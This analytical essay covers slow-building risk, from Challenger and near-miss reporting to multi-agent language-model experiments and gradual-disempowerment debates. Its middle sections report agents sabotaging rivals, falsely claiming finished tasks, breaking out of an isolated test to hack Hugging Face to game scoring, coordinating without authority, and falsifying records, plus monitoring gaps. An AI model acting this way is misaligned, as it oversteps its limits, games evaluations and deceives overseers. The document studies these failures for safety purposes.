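Anyone who reads about Challenger knows how the flight ended, and in 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed how much knowing an outcome distorts people's judgement of how likely it was. He had people read a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who didn't know the result gave the British about a one-in-three chance of winning. Those he told that the British had won thought, from the same description, that a British victory had been more likely than not. In a further experiment, people couldn't set the result aside even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

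Accident investigators also choose their cases by outcome, which is the mistake Boettiger and Hastings warned about in the search for tipping points. Harmless deviations are very common but rarely get an inquiry. The Columbia accident investigators found that foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the missions with usable pictures. NASA had also granted waivers for more than 3,000 of about 4,200 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle. A manager who stopped for every deviation would never have launched. Some deviations are improvements, since written rules can be out of date or needlessly strict.

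A deviation alone is therefore a poor predictor of disaster, but a run of harmless outcomes can also be poor evidence of safety. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight. NASA's managers put the risk at around one in 100,000 per flight, while some of its engineers put it nearer one in 100. The chance of 24 safe flights was 0.99²⁴, or 79 per cent, if those engineers were right, and almost 100 per cent if the managers were. The clean record was only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate, so it gave little reason to prefer that estimate. Over the shuttle's whole history, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Waymo's outgrown confirmation rule had an equally reassuring record, built up in small outages.

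Hindsight also can't explain warnings that people wrote down at the time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, told his managers in a July 1985 memo that a failed joint could kill people. Judging how much weight such a memo deserved would require a count of similar memos that warned of failures that never happened, and nobody seems to have made one. When a deviation is growing, it is usually sensible to measure the remaining safety margin, which costs less than stopping and doesn't require anyone to predict a disaster.

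### Remedies and the evidence for them

If people's standards move with experience, they can protect themselves by setting a limit in advance, as medical trials routinely do. In the 1990s the Women's Health Initiative began giving about 16,600 American women either a combination of hormones or a placebo. The researchers set statistical limits for harm beforehand, and an independent board monitored the results. In 2002 the number of breast cancers crossed its limit, and the researchers ended the treatment about three years early. The excess was eight cases a year for every 10,000 women. Doctors had been prescribing hormones for decades, but none could have noticed an increase that small among their own patients.

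That success also depended on a comparison group and on a board with no stake in continuing. The constraint on shuttle launches had neither. A limit is unlikely to hold if the people it inconveniences can waive it, and the managers responsible for keeping the boosters flying waived this one every time.

Outside review is meant to solve this problem. The Rogers Commission was surprised that witnesses never mentioned NASA's safety staff, and found that nobody had thought to invite any of them to the teleconference the night before the Challenger launch. NASA then set up a new safety office, but seventeen years later the Columbia investigators found that much of the safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money.

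An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much that dependence can matter. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose about half of 473 plants to come under new rules and left the rest under the old system. Each plant under the new rules got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than any accident report can supply. However, the auditors had a known limit and a measurable pollutant to check, and a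 reviewer of slow-building harm may have neither.

Records of near misses can provide warnings where accidents are too rare to learn from. In December 1974 a TWA crew descended too early near Washington and their airliner hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their mistakes in confidence to a shared system that NASA runs. Flying has become far safer since then, but aircraft, navigation and training have also improved, so it is hard to isolate the system's contribution.

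Organisations can collect reports of near misses and still draw the wrong lesson from them. In a 2008 study, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a fictional space mission. Participants rated the manager almost as highly when the mission escaped disaster by luck as when nothing had gone wrong. People who knew of a near miss were also more willing to take the same risk again. Before Zeebrugge, ferries belonging to the Herald's owner had sailed with their doors open several times without harm. Captains had asked for warning lights on the bridge, but the company refused.

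## What populations of language-model agents have shown so far

A language-model agent can write software and read a long report in seconds, yet know very little about the group it belongs to. It counts as a simple agent if it sees only its own task and a few recent messages, and tries only to complete that task. Some agents in the most serious incident so far were not simple in this sense, because they organised themselves and worked for the group.

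### A group preference that no agent started with

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether agents can settle on a shared convention without being told that they belong to a population. A program repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random, and each of the two chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent could see its last five games. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama.

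With three of the four models, every agent in the group was using the same letter by the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents reached agreement roughly as quickly as groups of 24.

Some letters won much more often than others. Individual preference was one reason, since agents that could choose from the whole alphabet overwhelmingly picked A. But groups also developed preferences that their members had not started with. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history, choosing between Q and M, picked M 50.8 per cent of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. Its second choice was also balanced, but by its third it picked M 56.3 per cent of the time.

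The bias came from how the agent responded to its earlier results. After a match it nearly always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched. An agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M in 85 per cent of cases. An agent that had tried Q and then M, and also failed both times, went back to Q in only 45 per cent. M therefore came up slightly more often, so agents that chose M matched slightly more often and kept using it. This feedback loop continued until the whole group used M.

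Testing one agent's first choice would not have revealed the bias. Ashery and colleagues traced it by giving an agent each of the likely histories in turn, so a test of a single agent can find the bias if the tester knows which histories to supply. An agent that remembers five games has 4⁵, or 1,024, possible histories when there are two letters to choose from, and 100⁵, or ten billion, when there are ten.

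The study gives a company less reason to be confident in a model that it has tested for bias only one conversation at a time. It doesn't show that prejudices against people arise in the same way as a group's preference for M over Q, which harms nobody.

### How many agents it takes to change a convention

Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added committed agents that always used the other one. If there were enough of them, the whole group switched; otherwise it stayed in a mixed state. This tipping point varied widely. In a group of 48 agents running on Llama 3, which remembered only three games, one committed agent (2 per cent) was enough to overturn the weaker letter. Overturning the stronger letter in a Llama 2 group took 67 per cent. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

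In an earlier experiment with people, Damon Centola and colleagues found a threshold of about 25 per cent. No single figure is safe to use for AI agents, because the threshold depends on the model and on which convention the group already holds.

For most of the models, the researchers allowed only 30 rounds for the switch, and a smaller minority might succeed given months. The researchers also added all the committed agents at once, so they did not test what an observer would see if such agents arrived one at a time. The experiment demonstrates a mechanism that could produce a sudden change after a slow build-up, but it included neither a fast failure nor slow drift.

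### Many copies of one agent

Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same choices without influencing each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports examples from experiments with its Claude models. When 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their working copy of the code. When another group had to build something impressive, more than half the agents chose one of the same two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

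Such habits are harmless until the agents need the same resource. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a turn 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. At 30 requests a second, one program would take about 22 hours to send 2.4 million requests, while 20 programs would take just over an hour.

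This fast failure resembles the queue of robotaxis waiting for remote staff. The same method could have worked for an agent that had the system to itself, so the agent would probably have passed if tested alone. An inspector who read its program might still have asked what would happen if every agent used that method.

### Groups that ignore what one member knows

Anthropic also tested whether agents can combine what they know. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual members showed that the other option was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

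In groups running on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, a majority chose the better option in about 85 per cent of 400 trials. Groups running on the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent, which is worse than a coin toss, although tied votes presumably counted as failures. A single agent given all the facts as a control chose correctly nearly every time.

A test that gives one agent all the facts would miss this weakness. Each bad decision takes only minutes, so the experiment shows neither a fast failure nor drift. But a company that used such groups for hiring could make many bad decisions over the years, and each would look reasonable because the group had agreed on it.

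People make similar mistakes. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research on conformity and on authority gradients in medicine, where junior staff may hesitate to correct a senior colleague. Rank mattered less in Anthropic's game-building experiment, where appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference and the games were bad under every arrangement.

### Agents with conflicting instructions

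In a third experiment, Anthropic asked three copies of a model to convert the same program into three different programming languages. At first, none knew about the others. The agents soon treated one another as saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work, and disguised their own code as someone else's.

Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time. Of the Mythos 5 runs, 98 per cent ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended when one agent locked out the others or didn't end at all. Better models may therefore reduce the problem, but greater ability alone doesn't seem to be enough, since Mythos agents often locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce.

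The escalation took minutes to hours, so this failure was also fast. An agent working alone would have had nobody to fight, but a tester could have exposed the behaviour by adding a simple scripted rival. Anthropic used that method to measure gullibility. One agent made decisions from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. At the highest rate, Mythos 5 was still right about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent. Scripted companions can reveal a weakness that a tester already suspects, but they are less likely to reveal one that nobody has thought of.

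Cooperation also had benefits. A team of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, while independent agents found 21. The team used about four times as much text, and roughly half the flaws it found were in code that the independent agents were not told to search. Within the same code, the two methods used about the same amount of text per flaw. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using both would have found more than either did alone.

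### Two weeks with live agents

Laboratory tasks usually end within a day. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues ran agents for two weeks and gave them lasting memory, email accounts, a chat service and control of their own computers. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them, some as ordinary users and others as attackers. Across the eleven cases the study describes, agents obeyed people who didn't own them, disclosed sensitive information, damaged systems and passed unsafe practices on to other agents.

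Two agents kept an exchange going for at least nine days, and nobody stopped it. This is closer to slow-building harm than anything in the shorter experiments, because no single message would have looked alarming and the cost grew with each one. But there is no sign that the exchange became more harmful over time, and comparing it with a baseline from its second day would not have shown a change. A limit on the total number of messages would have ended it.

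In several cases, agents also reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. This finding matters more for detecting slow harm, because an operator who counts completed tasks from the agents' reports would see a normal figure whether or not the agents had done the work.

Testers could have found many of these problems with one agent and one dishonest visitor, but the long exchange and the spread of unsafe practices needed at least two agents. The researchers were looking for failures and selected representative cases, so the study is good evidence that these failures can happen but doesn't show how often they would.

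### Three months before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they could all fetch software from a shared store, and they began leaving messages there.

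OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives a dated history of what the agents did and what its staff noticed.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote the first known file to the store | No known response |
| 12–13 May | Left notes asking for missing files, which other agents found | No known response |
| 26 May | Used the store to reach the internet | At about this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
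| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store | A security alert led staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it stopped working | Staff discovered the administrator access, took the store offline and began to rebuild it |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI had restarted the tests the day before |
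| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test and contact Hugging Face |

OpenAI stopped the test for good 69 days after the first message. The first security alert came after 46 days, and the test continued for another 23. An internal team had seen the messages within about two weeks, so much of the delay came after somebody already knew about them. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand in early July why the message board mattered.

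Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as several warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. As with the shuttle's damaged seals, staff investigated a sign of danger and allowed the activity to continue. But taking control of a shared server and crashing it are both large steps, so each warning sign was big enough to notice on its own, unlike the small additions that used up the factory's cooling.

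### How 700 agents joined

The break-in itself was fast. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs it from about 1,300 records of individual agents and the contents of the main message board. METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The main board began late on 8 July with a request for help, and 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages within three hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

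Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

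METR understands that no such check existed. If so, the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Their belief in the check came from a published description of the test, and hundreds of agents shared it. This was a correlated error, like the identical choices in Anthropic's experiments, and discussion among the agents didn't correct it.

Early on 11 July, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. After one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, participation rose to over 90 per cent that day. The jump resembles the riots in Granovetter's model, but the discovery also gave every agent a new reason to join at the same time, and the records don't separate the effect of that reason from the influence of other agents. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it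 would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

The agents were also no longer simple. Some took charge of others, and one sent hundreds of assignments although nobody had given it authority. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it. Others ran experiments that might help the rest, at the risk of failing their own tasks. In the classification by Hammond and colleagues, this behavior is closer to collusion than to an accident among agents that ignore the collective result.

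Testing agents individually could have revealed part of the problem, because on 8 May an agent working alone on an impossible task had tried to get around its restrictions. But dividing the labour required a group, and METR thinks that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have achieved some of the results alone. At least one agent judged the group's activity malicious and stayed out, but the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group.

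METR's account is limited because its team spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records. Those agents made mistakes that the team didn't catch for some time. About 7 per cent of the records contained entries that the agents had falsified. All the falsified entries METR found were small tests, but agents that can alter their own records could also damage the baseline people need to detect drift.

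### The slow change during training

The dated history does not explain why the message board came back so quickly. OpenAI's rebuild had erased the old messages, yet agents had a new board about a day after the tests restarted. Erasing the messages did not remove what the research model had learned, and OpenAI notes that the model had been in training while the earlier board existed.

OpenAI later searched the model's written reasoning from one of its training runs and found that agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they had no permission to use. Sometimes this helped them complete a task, and the training process rewarded them for it. The number of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

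This is the clearest example of slow drift in the evidence on language-model agents, and a monitor could easily have missed it. A running total of unauthorised messages would have shown no change, however long it ran, so the monitor would have needed to score how serious each message was. A single-agent test repeated during training might have detected the increased probing, but it could have detected the messages only if it included signs of other agents to write to.

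The evidence comes from one training run, and the company that trained the model analysed the run after the event, when it knew what to look for. METR's investigation didn't cover training. This drift plausibly made the July incident more likely, but nobody has tested that by training a similar model without the drift.

### What the incident shows about detection

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as operating under reduced safeguards. For the test, OpenAI had turned off the automated classifiers that normally detect and block dangerous hacking requests, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI also had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but it used this mainly on internal coding work and not on tests like ExploitGym.

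The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether a fully monitored service would notice a similar group of agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since agents wrote openly about cheating, but the company improved the monitoring after studying this incident. A fair test would use a failure that the monitoring's designers had not seen.

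The case is more informative about what happens after an alarm. OpenAI's ordinary security monitoring was still running and raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but only the third led staff to stop the test for good. More sensitive monitoring would have helped little on 27 June, because staff already knew about the message board and decided the test could continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule could shorten the delay in responding to sudden events, but it will do less for gradual changes that never set off a serious alert.

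### From hours to years

Companies want to run groups of agents for years, but Anthropic's experiments on conflict lasted four hours, its experiments on game-building lasted 12 hours, and Shapira's agents ran for two weeks. Repeating a short experiment helps with some questions. If 100 separate 12-hour runs produced no failures, the true rate could still be as high as one failure every 400 hours at the 95 per cent confidence level, or about 22 failures a year for one group in continuous use. Ruling out more than one failure a year would take about 2,190 12-hour runs without a failure.

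That calculation holds only if a group is no more dangerous in its thousandth hour than in its first. If danger grows with age, no number of fresh 12-hour runs will reveal it. Suppose the rate of some harmful behaviour doubles every six months. It rises by about 0.2 per cent in 12 hours and 5 per cent in two weeks, increases that would be very hard to distinguish from chance. After three years it is 64 times its original level.

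Researchers can speed up some slow processes. If harm depends on how many times agents interact, a few days may be enough, since the agents on the message board exchanged 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Researchers can also start a group in an advanced state, as Ashery and colleagues did when they filled every agent's memory with one convention before adding the committed minority. But they knew what that state looked like, and nobody knows what it looks like for a group that has worked in a company for three years.

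Other processes depend on people and can't be sped up. Staff come to trust the agents and check them less, managers remove the manual backup procedure, and customers change their behaviour. In Darius and colleagues' welfare scenario, the harm grows because discouraged people stop applying. A simulation can include such reactions only if its designers have thought of them.

Models also change too quickly for long studies. Anthropic found that agents from successive model generations differed greatly in how they handled conflict, so a three-year experiment would probably end with results about a model that few people still used. The experiments also mostly used copies of a single model, whereas agents in real markets and offices will often run on several different models.

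The short experiments are good evidence that a group can fail within hours even when its members would pass individual tests, but they tell us little about whether harm develops over years. A company could learn more by comparing a long-running group with a new one that uses the same models and receives the same tasks. Because the models are identical, any consistent difference must come from the memory, files and conventions the older group has accumulated. The company would have to keep the old model available and test both groups regularly, and the comparison still would not detect changes in the people who work with the groups.

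## Whether gradual accumulation could end in a society-wide catastrophe

Some researchers think the greater danger is how society changes around AI systems. They argue that AI could gradually weaken a society until it collapses or its people can no longer control it. If the damage were irreversible, it would be an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

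### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two routes to such a catastrophe. On the decisive route, an AI system far more capable than people pursues some goal, takes the resources it needs and abruptly destroys humanity. On the accumulative route, no single system is that dangerous. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Separate harms accumulate. AI systems spread false information, help criminals break into computers, put people out of work and extend surveillance. Each harm is serious but limited.
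2. The harms interact. For example, citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and democratic institutions weaken.
3. Resilience falls. Markets, governments and public trust become less able to absorb damage and recover from it.
4. An ordinary shock causes a collapse. Failures spread from one weakened system to the next, and society never recovers.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. It assumes that automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and that the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust the news, and regional conflicts grow into wars. But a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would devastate a healthy society too,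 so the scenario doesn't show how a modest shock could be enough.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord seems to rule out the accumulative route by defining a catastrophe as a "single decisive event" rather than a series of events that are bad in total. But he and Kasirzadeh could agree on every fact of the 2040 scenario. He could call the collapse the decisive event and the preceding years its background, while she would count those years as part of the cause. Ord's book also covers futures in which people can't coordinate to escape a world that none of them wanted.

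The disagreement is mostly about definitions, but the definition people choose affects what they monitor. People who expect a decisive event will monitor the most capable AI systems, while those who expect gradual accumulation will also monitor jobs, trust and power cuts. Choosing a definition doesn't answer the factual question of whether limited harms can make a society fragile enough to collapse permanently.

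### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that doesn't need a collapse. People influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, but the paper argues that it matters more that these systems can't work without people. AI that did people's work better and more cheaply would remove that dependence.

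Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does that work, people lose the influence their wages gave them over what companies make. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may also lose business to faster rivals that don't.

Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would have less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue.

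A cultural belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear with that community. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief whatever happened to the people who held it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the argument, singles this out as a strong point.

Losses in one area can cause losses in another. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on lobbying against limits on AI. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state uses taxes on AI profits to support unemployed citizens, they rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

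This could happen without any AI system intending it. A manager who automates a department to cut costs, a minister who automates a benefits office and a viewer who prefers AI-made films each make a reasonable choice, and the AI systems may do exactly what these people ask. Like the department heads in the overheating factory, none of these people considers the combined effect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also describes a loss of control through small, sensible decisions that each save time or money. It adds that people would lose the skills to take over again, while the systems would become harder and harder to switch off.

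The loss could be hard to notice because people might be getting richer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99 per cent of spending serves people and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other 1 per cent serves only to run AI systems and grows by 20 per cent a year. After 20 years, spending that serves people has grown by almost half and still makes up 79 per cent of the total. After 40 years it has more than doubled, but it makes up only 13 per cent of the total. Anyone who compared their living standards with the past would see steady improvement throughout.

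Earlier writers made similar arguments. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that machine learning would help people get what they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, which may not be what they want, such as fewer crimes. In 2021 Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that prefer to deal with one another because people slow them down. Once these companies could meet all of one another's needs, they would have no commercial reason to protect people. Kulveit and colleagues extended this reasoning to culture and the state.

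### Does damage outpace repair?

Total harm can level off even while new harm keeps arriving. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year AI does 10 units of damage to a society and people repair a fifth of the existing damage. The total levels off at 50 units, where repairs match new damage. If people repair only a twentieth each year, it levels off at 200. For the damage to keep growing, AI must do more harm every year or people must become less and less able to repair it. Both accounts rely heavily on people losing that ability.

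Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August, objects that both accounts largely ignore repair. He says that they include only the feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. In his view they don't specify the social mechanisms involved, by which he means the recurring ways in which people, institutions and beliefs shape what a technology does. He names several that could change the outcome:

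- People act on what they believe about AI as well as on its actual effects. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and fear of AI could similarly lead to limits on it before much harm occurs.
- People who lose out may organise. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI.
- Countries differ. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, so a single worldwide path is unlikely.
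- People may grow attached to AI companions or resent them as a threat to their freedom, which could divide a society into supporters and opponents of AI.

Jedlička calls a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development a "social singularity". It could come before AI has the abilities that people fear.

His charge that people appear only as onlookers is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and describes citizens who resist surveillance, although this leads to more of it. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether states, markets and culture would keep one another in check, and argue that the links between them can also spread the damage. But neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues estimate how strong the opposition would be or when it would succeed, so they cannot show that damage would outpace repair.

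The precedents are also mixed. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, soldiers suppressed the Luddites, and the machines spread. The American screenwriters won limits on AI after nearly five months on strike, largely because the studios needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take away that bargaining power. If they are right, resistance is most likely to succeed while employers and governments still need people, so it matters a great deal whether people act in advance, as Jedlička thinks they may.

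Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues appear to have published a reply. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment. He also warns against survivorship bias, since past escapes from technological traps don't guarantee future ones.

### Adaptation, ownership and control

People adapted to earlier automation by moving into new kinds of work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this was possible because earlier machines took over only narrow tasks, whereas AI could learn the new tasks as well. If they are right, labour-market data should show that people who lose their jobs to AI find it harder and harder to get new ones at similar pay.

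People could also live on income from owning AI systems, and their spending would continue to guide the economy. Kulveit and colleagues offer the counterexample of England's landed aristocrats, who started in a strong position but lost power to industrialists. Many aristocrats stayed rich and influential for generations, though, so the example is better evidence of a relative loss than of ruin. Ownership also wouldn't protect people who owned no AI systems.

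People can hand over tasks without losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets out how humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A taxi passenger, for example, decides where to go without touching the wheel. But the passenger must be able to notice a wrong turn and stop the car, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of ability.

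*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the argument depends on today's institutions serving people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If they don't, it would take less further decline to reach a catastrophe, and remedies that rely on those institutions may fail.

### Slow harms that institutions have corrected

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) recounts how governments dealt with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators. In 1974 scientists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to phase them out, and the treaty took effect in 1989. It helped that British scientists had measured ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s and could show in 1985 how far it had fallen. Only a few companies made CFCs, and they were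 able to develop substitutes.

Leaded petrol took much longer to phase out. It went on sale in 1923, and doctors warned of its dangers within two years, but the last country to sell it for cars did not stop until 2021. Institutions can therefore correct a slow harm, but it may take them from about a decade to a century.

Governments were still able to ban CFCs and lead, which shows that a harm isn't permanent just because it builds slowly. These cases don't refute gradual disempowerment, because AI might also weaken the institutions that could correct its harms, but that claim needs good evidence.

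### How much support each step has

Some measurements support the claim that harms accumulate. German petrol stations kept their higher margins after they adopted pricing software, and facts disappeared as a language model repeatedly rewrote articles. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that such harms attract less attention than a single disaster, but describes its scenario as an illustration rather than evidence. None of this work shows society-wide damage.

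Engineered systems provide direct evidence that failures can interact. In Italy in 2003, power failures disabled communications that operators needed to control the grid, which helped a blackout spread across most of the country. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such links can matter. If power, banking and communications each fail independently on 1 per cent of days, all three fail together about once in 2,700 years. If a power failure gives banking a 20 per cent chance of failing the same day, and the two failures together give communications a 20 per cent chance of failing, all three fail together about once in seven years, even if each system still fails on only 1 per cent of days. Researchers have studied some links between social harms, such as unemployment and distrust, but nobody has measured the whole network in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

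The idea that resilience falls unnoticed rests mainly on an analogy with lakes and other systems that have tipping points. Nobody has shown that societies have a similar tipping point, and people can respond to warnings in ways that the organisms in a lake can't. Researchers could test the idea by measuring whether cities that depend heavily on AI recover more slowly than other cities from similar power cuts or cyberattacks.

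The usual analogy for the final shock comes from finance. Chin cites the 2010 market crash, which came after years of growth in automated trading. But prices soon recovered, so the crash is not evidence of permanent damage. Kasirzadeh cites COVID-19 to show how quickly a crisis can spread through a connected world. The pandemic killed millions of people, but world output fell by only about 3 per cent in 2020 and passed its earlier level the next year, which suggests considerable resilience.

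The argument is weakest in its claim that a collapse would be permanent. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) count the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's people, as a catastrophe that still allowed recovery. They cite earlier work that describes an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation as possible but extremely unlikely. Kasirzadeh replies that today's civilisation is far more interconnected than any before it. This interconnection explains why a collapse might reach everyone, but it doesn't show that the survivors could never rebuild.

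Gradual disempowerment avoids this problem because it requires no physical collapse, but it still has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions: people have lost meaningful influence, and they will never again have a realistic way to regain it. A survey could show that people have little influence now. It is much harder to see what evidence could prove that they will never regain it, at least early enough for the proof to be useful.

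Oil-rich states offer a real-world test of the claim that governments listen less when they don't need people's taxes. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared many countries and found that those dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The claim is plausible, but institutions that are already strong may withstand the effect. Even oil states need officials and soldiers, so they can't show what would happen if governments needed neither.

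The evidence is too uneven for anyone to give a reliable probability for the whole sequence, and Chin doesn't attempt one. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, but this was a personal judgement. Any estimate depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. If each of five steps had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the sequence would have a 33 per cent chance of completing. At 30 per cent for each step, the chance would be about 0.2 per cent.

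### What would count for or against

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking people's influence through economic, cultural and political measures. A few existing figures could serve as a baseline.

| What to measure | Present value | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of US income | About 60 per cent of GDP over the long run, or under 55 per cent in 2025 on a narrower measure | It falls fastest where companies use AI most | It holds steady as AI does more of the work |
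| US consumer spending | About 70 per cent of GDP | It keeps shrinking as a share while output grows | It keeps pace with output |
| Income and payroll taxes | More than four-fifths of US federal revenue | Taxes on AI profits replace them, and governments respond less to voters | Revenue shifts, but governments respond as before |
| Conversations in which an AI model could severely distort a user's beliefs, values or actions | Fewer than one in 1,000 in a study of Claude | The share keeps rising | The share falls as developers improve their models |
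| Time to recover from similar power cuts or cyberattacks | No standard record | It grows with dependence on AI | It stays the same or shrinks |
| Time to withdraw a harmful AI system | No standard record | It grows from year to year | Authorities continue to withdraw such systems quickly |

None of these measures is conclusive alone. Kulveit and colleagues describe workers' share of US income as remarkably stable for over a century. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' narrower measure, which covers nonfarm businesses, was above 60 per cent for most of the late twentieth century and has since fallen below 55 per cent. Much of that fall came before companies used language models, so a further decline wouldn't show that AI was responsible. Comparing industries that adopt AI at different times would give better evidence, as it did for petrol stations.

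The figure for conversations comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The rate was higher in personal matters such as relationships, and it rose over the period studied. Users tended to rate these conversations more favourably, so user satisfaction would be a misleading measure of safety. The study assessed potential harm from the conversations themselves and could not track what users did afterwards.

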